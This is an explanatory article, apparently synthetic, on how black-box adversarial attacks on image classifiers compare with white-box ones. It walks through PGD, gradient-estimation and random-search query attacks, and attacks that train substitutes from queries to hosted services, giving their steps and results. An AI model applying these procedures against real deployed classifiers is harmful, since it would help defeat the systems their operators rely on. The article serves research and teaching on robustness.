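# How black-box adversarial attack strength relates to white-box attack strength

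## White-box and black-box attackers, and three meanings of attack strength

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker may change a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier that had named the right object may then name a different one with high confidence. Researchers sort attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training, and can use them to compute how the output responds to every part of the input. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's outputs, other models, or both.

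Adversarial examples predate deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found adversarial examples by following gradients, which requires white-box access. Black-box attacks on deep image classifiers came later. The earliest listed in Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, dates from February 2016.

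### What counts as a successful attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, gives the usual definition of a successful attack. An attack on an input x with correct label y succeeds if it finds a change δ, within an agreed perturbation set, such that the model's top class for x + δ is not y. Without the restriction to this set, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The set usually contains every change of size at most ε in some norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, no single coordinate may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, ε is conventionally 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same.

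Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the set. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and impractical for large ones, so testers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack would make the model misclassify some of these inputs, so the resulting figure is only an upper bound. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, so the test attacks still made it misclassify about one in five of the images it had originally classified correctly.

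Attack success rate describes the same test from the attacker's side. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines it as the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack works, whereas robust accuracy is a share of the whole test set. If any wrong class counts as a success, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For example, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy has 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% robust accuracy under an attack with a 40% success rate.

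*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of the knowledge that attack papers assume the attacker has, also uses a success rate whose base includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack. It warns that this rate makes attacks on poor models look stronger than they are. One defended model in its comparison misclassifies 69.58% of images under attack, but it misclassifies 37.44% without any attack, so the attack succeeded on about half of the images the model had classified correctly.

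### From full weights to no queries

An attacker who has the weights can run the model privately, as often as their hardware allows, and compute its gradients. An attacker with score access gets a number for every class, often a probability, though some services return scores for only the top few classes. An attacker with label access gets only the name of the top class. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition service that reports only a match or a mismatch. Some attackers get no answers before the final attempt, such as a malware writer who cannot test their malware on the victim's scanner.

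In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an attack on a substitute model they have full access to, then tries the result on the target without querying it first. A query attack instead sends inputs to the target and uses the outputs to choose the next input. Many methods combine the two. Query attacks are limited by the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send, which is reduced by rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid detection. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a sealed, encrypted enclave, where the attacker can query it without limit but cannot see its weights.

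Fenaux and Kerschbaum define the ordering precisely by saying that one source of information dominates another if an efficient procedure can compute the second from the first. An attacker who has the model's weights can run it to compute the scores, and the scores are enough to find the label, which is the one with the highest score. Knowledge of the architecture alone does not fit in this ordering, because an attacker can't compute the scores from it. NIST calls such mixed cases "grey-box". Its definition of a white-box attacker is also wider than the one above, and includes knowledge of the training data and any defence the target's owner has added.

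### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the attack to train and test against. One step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss (a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label y), α for the step size and Π for the return to the perturbation set. In order, the attacker does the following.

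1. Start from the original input or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one number per coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. It is the step that needs the weights.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a coordinate has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
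5. Repeat, for 20 steps in Jung and Szyller's experiments, and restart from other random points if the run fails.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a faster predecessor, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε.

PGD is a local search, so it could miss the worst point in the set. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They allowed that isolated worse points might exist where gradient methods can't find them, and their conjecture does not cover attacks that search in some other way.

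### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a classifier takes three inputs and outputs the sign of f(x) = w·x, where w = (2, −1, 0.5). The input x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it positive. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1.

A white-box attacker reads the weights, then lowers the coordinates with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.1. The new input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.05, and the label flips. PGD with α = 0.04 reaches the same input in three steps. The first two steps lower the score to 0.16 and then 0.02. The third would move each coordinate 0.12 from its starting value, but the projection limits the change to 0.1, so the score ends at −0.05. One step of size ε would have given the same result, because the slope of a linear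 function is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability.

The largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score: the sum tends to grow with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. Here the label can flip only if ε exceeds a threshold of 0.3/3.5, about 0.086. At ε = 0.08 the largest drop is 0.28, so no allowed change works, whatever the attacker knows. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a change of twice the threshold, about 0.171 per coordinate, which reverses the score to −0.3.

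An attacker who has neither the weights nor any queries can move every coordinate by 0.1 but has to guess the directions. Only one of the eight combinations succeeds, because even the smallest mistake, moving the third coordinate the wrong way, cuts the drop to 0.25.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can work out its weights in four queries. Suppose the attacker does not know that the model lacks a constant term, and so treats it as w·x + b. They send (0, 0, 0), and the answer is b. They then send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and subtract b from each answer to get the weights. The four answers are 0, 2, −1 and 0.5, so b is 0 and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker can then calculate the same adversarial example as the white-box attacker.

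The argument holds for any number of inputs d. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) shows that d + 1 score queries are necessary and sufficient to recover a logistic regression model, because the attacker can undo the conversion into a probability and then only has to solve linear equations. In the paper's experiments on two-class data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and at most 113, and each copy agreed with its original on every input tested.

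### Why deep networks are harder

With a deep network, the equations are no longer linear, and the fitting procedure is not guaranteed to find the true weights. The same 2016 experiments included a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown weights. After 11,125 score queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Current networks are much larger, with millions of weights or far more.

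Deep networks also make the white-box attacker's task harder. In the linear example one gradient describes the whole function, but in a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a short distance away. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found it false: an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the function bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A single gradient step still often works. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4% at ε = 0.25. But the step is only a good first guess. No formula gives the exact worst change, so even an attacker who knows every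 weight has to search for it and may not find it.

### Three things "stronger" can mean

Once both attackers are searching, "stronger" stops being a single comparison.

Attack strength can mean having more options in principle, although an option helps only an attacker who knows how to use it. By this measure the white-box attacker is at least as strong as the black-box attacker, because someone who holds the weights can run any query privately. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this when it treats white-box results as a cautious estimate of robustness to less informed attackers.

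Attack strength can also mean how good the best known algorithm is. Croce and Hein reran the tests of 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a bundle of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy came out lower than first reported for all but one of them, by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases. These drops came from a better method, since the testers' access to the models had not improved. Suya and colleagues built the best attack yet for targets that return scores for the top few classes, but it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the label. An attacker with the scores could ignore them and run the label-only attack, so the extra information cannot explain the gap. The label-only attacks did better because researchers had put more work into that setting.

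Lastly, strength can mean succeeding with fewer resources. Bhambri and colleagues call an attack superior if it uses the fewest resources, and count queries first. Suya and colleagues also count the attacker's own computing time. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) drops the assumption that all queries count equally, and its method for unequal queries gets improvements of up to 40% in some settings. The resources needed to get the model's weights count too. An attacker needs none if the developer has published the weights, but may need a prohibitive amount if the model is behind a well-guarded interface.

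*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly separates an attacker's knowledge, the constraints on the attack and the computing effort. The constraints need to be the same for all attackers being compared, since an attacker with a larger ε will look stronger in every sense.

Much of the disagreement about white-box and black-box attacks comes from mixing these meanings. Mądry and colleagues call black-box attacks weaker, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against those they tried, compared with 46% against white-box PGD. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, report a black-box attack that outperforms gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. The two results are compatible because each compares particular algorithms on particular models, and neither shows which kind of attacker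 is stronger in principle. *Divided We Fall* (2025) mixes meanings within one paragraph, calling white-box adversaries "the most effective and destructive" and then adding that real attackers cannot get such access. If they could not, white-box attacks would do little damage in practice, but attackers do have this access to every model with public weights.

Separating the three meanings of attack strength leaves three questions that can be argued on evidence. The first is whether queries can replace weights. That depends on the available algorithms and the resources they need, and the answer for three inputs may not hold for three million weights. The second is what a guarantee against white-box attackers covers, which depends on the in-principle ranking of attackers and on exactly how the perturbation set is defined. The third is which attacker defenders should plan for. That depends largely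 on how hard it is for an attacker to get the weights and how long the defender can keep them secret.

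## Query attacks that use no substitute model

The four queries that recovered the three-input classifier gave slopes that hold for every input. A deep network's slopes change with the input, so the attacker has to measure them again after every move. PGD needs only the slopes at the current input. Computing them is the only step that uses the weights, and an attacker with score access can replace that computation with an estimate.

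### Gradients one coordinate at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, were the first to build a gradient-based attack on a deep network from such estimates. Let f be the loss, which the attacker can compute from the returned scores, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The estimate for coordinate i is

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h.

To estimate the slope of the loss for one colour value, the attacker queries the target with that value raised by h and again with it lowered by h, then divides the difference in loss by 2h. ZOO uses h = 0.0001. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope until the difference between the two outputs is lost in rounding error or in noise that the target's owner has added.

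Estimating a gradient with two-sided finite differences takes two queries per coordinate. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so one gradient requires 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would require about six million. A one-sided version compares each nudged input with the original and needs only 150,529 queries per gradient, but it is less accurate. White-box attackers get the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

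ZOO avoids most of these queries by never estimating a whole gradient. At each step it picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those coordinates. For large images it also searches for a 32 × 32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 coordinates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's attack, a leading white-box attack of the time that looks for the smallest change that works. On CIFAR-10 both attacks succeeded on every image when any wrong class would do, and ZOO's changes were about 11% larger. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. The ImageNet runs still allowed 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries per image. In one deliberately hard case, the attack had to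 get a bagel classified as a grand piano, and it first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

An attacker can also change every coordinate at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, with each coordinate taken from a normal distribution, and computes

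ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ,

where σ sets how far each query strays from x. The bracket measures how steeply the loss rises along uᵢ. Directions in which it rises steeply get a large weight, directions in which it falls get a negative one, and the weighted average approaches the gradient as n grows. PGD then runs as usual, with the sign of ĝ in place of the sign of the true gradient.

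Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA differs mainly in that each coordinate of the direction is +1 or −1, so it is easy to check by hand on the classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5). There are four possible directions, not counting reversals, which give the same result.

| Direction u | Measured slope u·w | Slope × direction |
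|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |

The average of the last column is (2, −1, 0.5), which is exactly w. A single row can be badly off; the second has the wrong sign in two of its three coordinates. But a small enough step along any row's "slope × direction" raises the loss or leaves it about the same, because the slope along that vector is the square of the measured slope, which is never negative.

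With three inputs, the random-direction method needs four pairs of queries, one more than the coordinate method. It saves queries in high dimensions, where the attacker can stop long before the average converges. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about √(k/d). For a 224 × 224 image, about 1,500 pairs of queries, one hundredth of what the coordinate method needs, give a cosine of about 0.1.

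Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested a query attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input coordinates. The attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class while changing each coordinate by at most ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate one full two-sided gradient on the same network. Uesato and colleagues tried several attacks of this kind and thought the choice among them relatively unimportant.

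### How good the gradient has to be

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much error in the gradient an attack can tolerate. They took the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates, and set the other signs at random. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, only a little better than guessing. One step of size 0.05 in that direction still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 images.

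The linear example explains this. The coin flips roughly cancel, which leaves about a fifth of the increase that a perfect gradient would give. For many images a fifth is enough, because ordinary classifiers fail at changes much smaller than the ε that researchers usually allow. A rough gradient may therefore not be enough against a model trained to resist attacks, where the attacker has a smaller margin.

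Choosing the coordinates well helps too. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, used the 30% of coordinates with the largest slopes, and got misclassification rates of about 70%. But a black-box attacker doesn't know in advance which coordinates those are.

### Using what is known about gradients in advance

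*Prior Convictions* also contains a theorem that seems to limit how far the number of queries can be reduced. Each pair of queries in a random direction gives one linear equation for the unknown gradient. With far fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit, and the standard choice is the shortest one, the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that the NES estimate is almost as well aligned with the true gradient as this solution, and that the gap shrinks as the number of queries falls relative to the number of coordinates. Least squares is, in a precise statistical sense, the best estimator when nothing else is known about the gradient.

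Attackers can also use two regularities in the gradient. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, and their cosine was typically about 0.9 along the path of an NES attack. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole square tile. Using tiles k pixels wide divides the number of unknowns by k². The attack in *Prior Convictions* uses both regularities. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient across rounds, and in each round it corrects the estimate with two queries and then moves the image a little. The attack is called Bandits because its correction rule comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which one learns only the result of the option chosen.

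The table gives results on Inception-v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, counting any wrong class as a success. In the ℓ₂ columns, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead of on its largest coordinate.

| Attack | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ₂ | Failure rate, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, earlier steps only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
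| Bandits, earlier steps and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

These averages count only successful attacks, which makes the weaker methods look better than they are. In the second row, the average rises slightly even though the attack has improved, because it now succeeds on harder images where NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the full method needed 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES, under the ℓ∞ limit, and 999, compared with 2,938, under the ℓ₂ limit.

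### When the target returns only a label

These methods don't work directly when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because small changes to a typical image leave the label the same and every measured difference is zero. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead built a score from labels by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the desired class came up. Their attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

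*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced a method that needs far fewer queries. At the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, a small change to the input can alter the label, so each label there gives information about which directions lead to misclassification. The attack starts from any misclassified input, such as the original image blended with enough noise, and moves it closer to the original in rounds.

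1. Find the boundary by bisection. Query the point halfway between the original and the misclassified input, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat. For a 224 × 224 image under the ℓ₂ norm, the recommended precision takes about 26 queries.
2. Estimate the direction. Send B inputs, each a tiny random step uᵦ from the boundary point, and record φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is (1/B) · Σ φᵦ·uᵦ.
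3. Move in that direction, away from the correct class. If the new point turns out to be classified correctly, halve the step until it isn't.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

The second step works because a smooth boundary looks flat up close. Random steps to one side of it get +1 and steps to the other side get −1. Multiplying each step by its sign makes them all point to the same side, so their average is perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the gradient there. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected estimate lines up with the true gradient as the random steps shrink. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of coordinates, so they use smaller steps for larger images. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so this step uses most of the queries.

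HopSkipJump has a misclassified image from the start and uses its queries to bring that image closer to the original, with no fixed ε. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, the median ℓ₂ distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Spread evenly over the image, the change per colour value fell from about 6 levels out of 255 to about half a level. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries brought about 70% of the adversarial images within the usual limit of 8/255, while the earlier Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do the same. The Boundary Attack takes random steps along the boundary and discards those that lead back to the correct class, whereas HopSkipJump uses the information from such failures.

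### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, again needs the model's scores but does not estimate a gradient. It uses random search, in which the attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and repeats. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full ε at random.
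2. Choose a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, or 50 × 50 pixels out of 224 × 224. Its area halves at fixed points in the run, much as a gradient method reduces its step size.
3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and set every pixel in the square to the original value plus or minus ε.
4. Send the result to the target and compute the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
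5. If this margin has fallen, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Stop when the margin is negative, since the label is then wrong, or when the budget runs out.

Each proposal uses one query. Every colour value stays at the edge of the allowed range from the first query to the last, except in pixels that are already nearly black or white.

With ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 0.3% of images. On two other ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, it never failed and averaged 73 and 31 queries. In the same tests, Bandits averaged 957 queries on Inception-v3, 727 on ResNet-50 and 394 on VGG-16. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

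The shape of the changes accounts for most of this efficiency. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares on ResNet-50 with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, the average rose from 73 queries to 401. With rectangles, the average was 93. They argue that squares work better because these networks begin with convolutional filters, which process small square windows of the image, and a square contains more whole windows than any other shape of the same area. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

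These figures are from 2019, but the attack is still effective. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for a new attack, RIBA. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, both attacks succeeded on all 9,498 images tested. Square Attack averaged 147 queries with a median of 67, and RIBA averaged 107 with a median of 50. On ImageNet, Square Attack averaged 221 queries with a median of 31 against Inception-v3, and 204 with a median of 102 against a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the image into patches. RIBA's median on the transformer was 22.5% lower, but its averages on ImageNet were slightly higher than Square Attack's. So a score attack on an undefended image classifier now takes between a few dozen and a few hundred queries. Attacks that see only the predicted label still need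 more queries, thousands rather than dozens according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

Square Attack is less suited to an attacker who wants the smallest change, because it uses the whole of ε from the start. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), a new method based on smoothing matched Square Attack's 100% success rate on samples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller changes, though it succeeded less often on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues also say in their review that gradient estimation does better when the aim is to minimise the change, while gradient-free search tends to do better when ε is fixed.

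### Do these attacks contain a hidden substitute?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that one could view ZOO "as if it was" a white-box attack on the target itself, with no loss from transfer between models. There is a fair argument, though, that gradient estimation involves a substitute model, even if the same can't be said of every query attack.

Once the attacker has an estimate ĝ at the point x, they also have a small model of the target:

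m(x + δ) = f(x) + ĝ·δ.

The model m is linear, and the attacker knows all its weights, which are the entries of ĝ. As with the three-input classifier, the best white-box attack moves each coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign. With moves of size α, this is exactly one step of PGD. If earlier steps have used part of the allowance, stopping each move at the ε limit is still optimal, because the coordinates do not interact in a linear model. The attacker then sends the result to the target, hoping that the change that raised m also raises f. The least-squares theorem strengthens the argument by showing that NES does about as well as explicitly fitting a linear model to the target's answers. HopSkipJump does something similar with a flat model of the boundary.

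By the same argument, ordinary PGD would also be a substitute attack, and the term would no longer distinguish the two methods. At every step, a white-box attacker running PGD also replaces the network with a linear function and moves to the best point of that function. The only difference is that PGD uses the exact gradient instead of an estimate. It is more informative to describe gradient estimation as the white-box algorithm run on noisy measurements. Its linear model is a substitute only in a loose sense, because the attacker discards or revises it after each step and can't use it to classify a second image.

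Random search doesn't use a substitute model even in the loose sense that counts an estimated gradient as one. If the target stopped answering halfway through an attack, an attacker who had just estimated a gradient could still work out one more step that would probably help. An attacker running Square Attack would have only the current image and its margin, and couldn't tell whether the next square, drawn from a distribution fixed before the attack began, was a good one. Calling the image and margin a "model" of the target would make the claim that query attacks use a substitute true by definition, because any procedure that remembers its best result so far would count.

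There is no sharp line between estimating a gradient and random search, but Square Attack is clearly random search, because its proposals change whole blocks of pixels by 2ε, far too much for a local slope to describe. With smaller proposals, random search can follow the gradient without estimating it. If the proposals are equally likely in all directions, the ones that lower the margin point downhill on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of Square Attack, with an independent sign for each pixel and shrinking steps, converges to a point where the gradient vanishes, though the proof ignores the limit ε and does not cover the version they recommend. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, study a method that lies between the two families. It samples points around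 the current one and moves to their weighted average, with more weight on better points. With many samples and suitable settings, this approximates a gradient step, as NES does. If the weighting becomes extreme, the method moves to the best sample.

The use of stripes and squares draws on knowledge about neural networks, which the designers gained partly by experimenting on their own networks. That knowledge probably explains the median of one query on VGG-16. The attack still uses no substitute model, because the attacker computes nothing on other networks when attacking an image.

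Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, is the hardest to classify. It starts with a guess at the sign of every coordinate of the gradient, flips all of them, and keeps the flip if the loss is no lower. It then does the same with each half of the coordinates, each quarter, and so on. Like Square Attack, it tries changes and uses the loss to decide which to keep, but the result is an estimate of the gradient's signs. If the loss is close to linear over the distances involved, the attack is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method once it has worked down to single coordinates. For a 224 × 224 image, the guarantee holds only after 524,288 queries, more than it takes to estimate the full gradient with two-sided differences. In practice the attack needs far fewer queries, averaging 471 on Inception-v3 in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests.

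RIBA clearly uses a substitute model, even though each one covers only a single image. For each image it trains a small network, with one hidden layer of six units, to predict from a proposed change how close the target will come to an error. Between queries it updates this network 40 times and then takes 120 gradient steps to find changes that the network rates highly. The attacker has full access to the small network and attacks it in place of the target, which is what "substitute model" means. Krone and colleagues compare RIBA with attacks that need no surrogate. RIBA needs none at the start, but it builds one from the target's answers as it runs.

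## Query attacks that train a substitute model

Each of RIBA's small networks works for only one image. An attacker can also use queries to train a larger substitute that classifies any input, as the target does, and then attack that substitute using its weights. The claim that query attacks are white-box attacks on a substitute model is most literally true here. The attacker takes four steps.

1. Send inputs to the target and record its answers.
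2. Train a substitute to give the same answers.
3. Run a white-box attack, such as PGD, on the substitute. This takes no queries.
4. Submit the result to the target.

The first two steps are a form of model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" to mean how closely a substitute matches its target. High fidelity on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that step 4 will work, because an input that fools the substitute must also fool the target. This is more likely when the two models have similar gradients.

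### Growing the training data

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the method for an attacker who sees only labels and has no large labelled data set. The hard part was choosing the queries. Nobody can send every possible image, and substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues started from a small set of plausible inputs and used the substitute itself to pick the next ones:

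S_new = S ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)) : x in S }.

Here S is the current training set, y is the label the target gave to x, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The attacker makes one new input from each x in S by shifting x in the direction that changes F_y fastest for a step of size λ. The attacker then queries the target for labels on the new inputs, retrains the substitute on the larger set and repeats. The idea is that the attacker needs more labels where the output varies most. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

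For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks. The service produced a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and kept its architecture and weights hidden. Starting from 150 other MNIST digits, the researchers trained a substitute that classified 81.20% of test digits correctly. They then made adversarial images by attacking the substitute with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of them. When they started from 100 digits in their own handwriting, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00%, but the MetaMind model still misclassified 78.72% of the images.

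They then attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained for them on the same digits. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered images when the substitute was a neural network and when it was a logistic regression.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
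| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements in the middle row slow the growth of the training set. After three rounds of doubling, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round, which gives 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. The attacker also reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. In a separate test on a neural network, that change alone raised agreement between the substitute and the target from 78.01% to 89.28%.

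These results showed that an attacker could fool a hidden model with a few thousand labels, but the conditions were easy. The targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had ordered through their own accounts, not products in public use. A change of 0.3 is about 76 levels out of 255, compared with the usual 8 on CIFAR-10. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, and the service returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues discarded so that the attack used only labels. With those probabilities, an attacker could in principle have recovered the model exactly in about 785 queries, one more than its number of inputs.

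The attack failed against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues had adversarially trained at ε = 0.3. Only 1.31% of the images computed on the substitute fooled the classifier. The same single-step method succeeded 0.91% of the time when they ran it on the target's own weights, so a better substitute would probably not have helped.

### Harder images and larger budgets

Natural colour images are a harder test. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Papernot and colleagues' method against a CIFAR-10 network, with 150,000 label queries and pixel changes of at most 8/255. The method's best success rate was 10.76%.

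One method relies on a public image generator for most of the substitute's training. The attacker prompts the generator with "a photo of a" followed by each class name and collects 200,000 synthetic images. The class names serve as labels, so the attacker can train a first substitute without querying the target. On CIFAR-10, this substitute reached 80.6% accuracy. The attacker then has the target label some of the synthetic images and adjusts the substitute to match. With 150,000 queries, attacks on the substitute fooled the target 70.79% of the time when the attacker could see only the target's predicted labels, and 98.68% of the time when the attacker could see its scores.

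Shi and colleagues also found that increasing the query budget from 10,000 to 200,000 raised the attack's success rate from 68.79% to 99.32%, while the substitute's accuracy on ordinary images rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%. These figures are probably for score access, since 99.32% is far above the label-access result at 150,000 queries.

The score-access figures need some caution because they show a pattern that separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. In all six versions of the attack, the reported success rate on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, is exactly one percentage point higher than on CIFAR-10. For example, 98.68% becomes 99.68% and 63.95% becomes 64.95%.

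A substitute's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well attacks computed on it will transfer. Shi and colleagues report that accuracy and attack success rise together as the budget grows. But when they tested substitutes at different points in the training on synthetic images, attack success peaked within the first five passes through the data and then fell, even as accuracy kept rising. Papernot and colleagues had found something similar with traffic signs. Attacks computed on a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, attacks computed on substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

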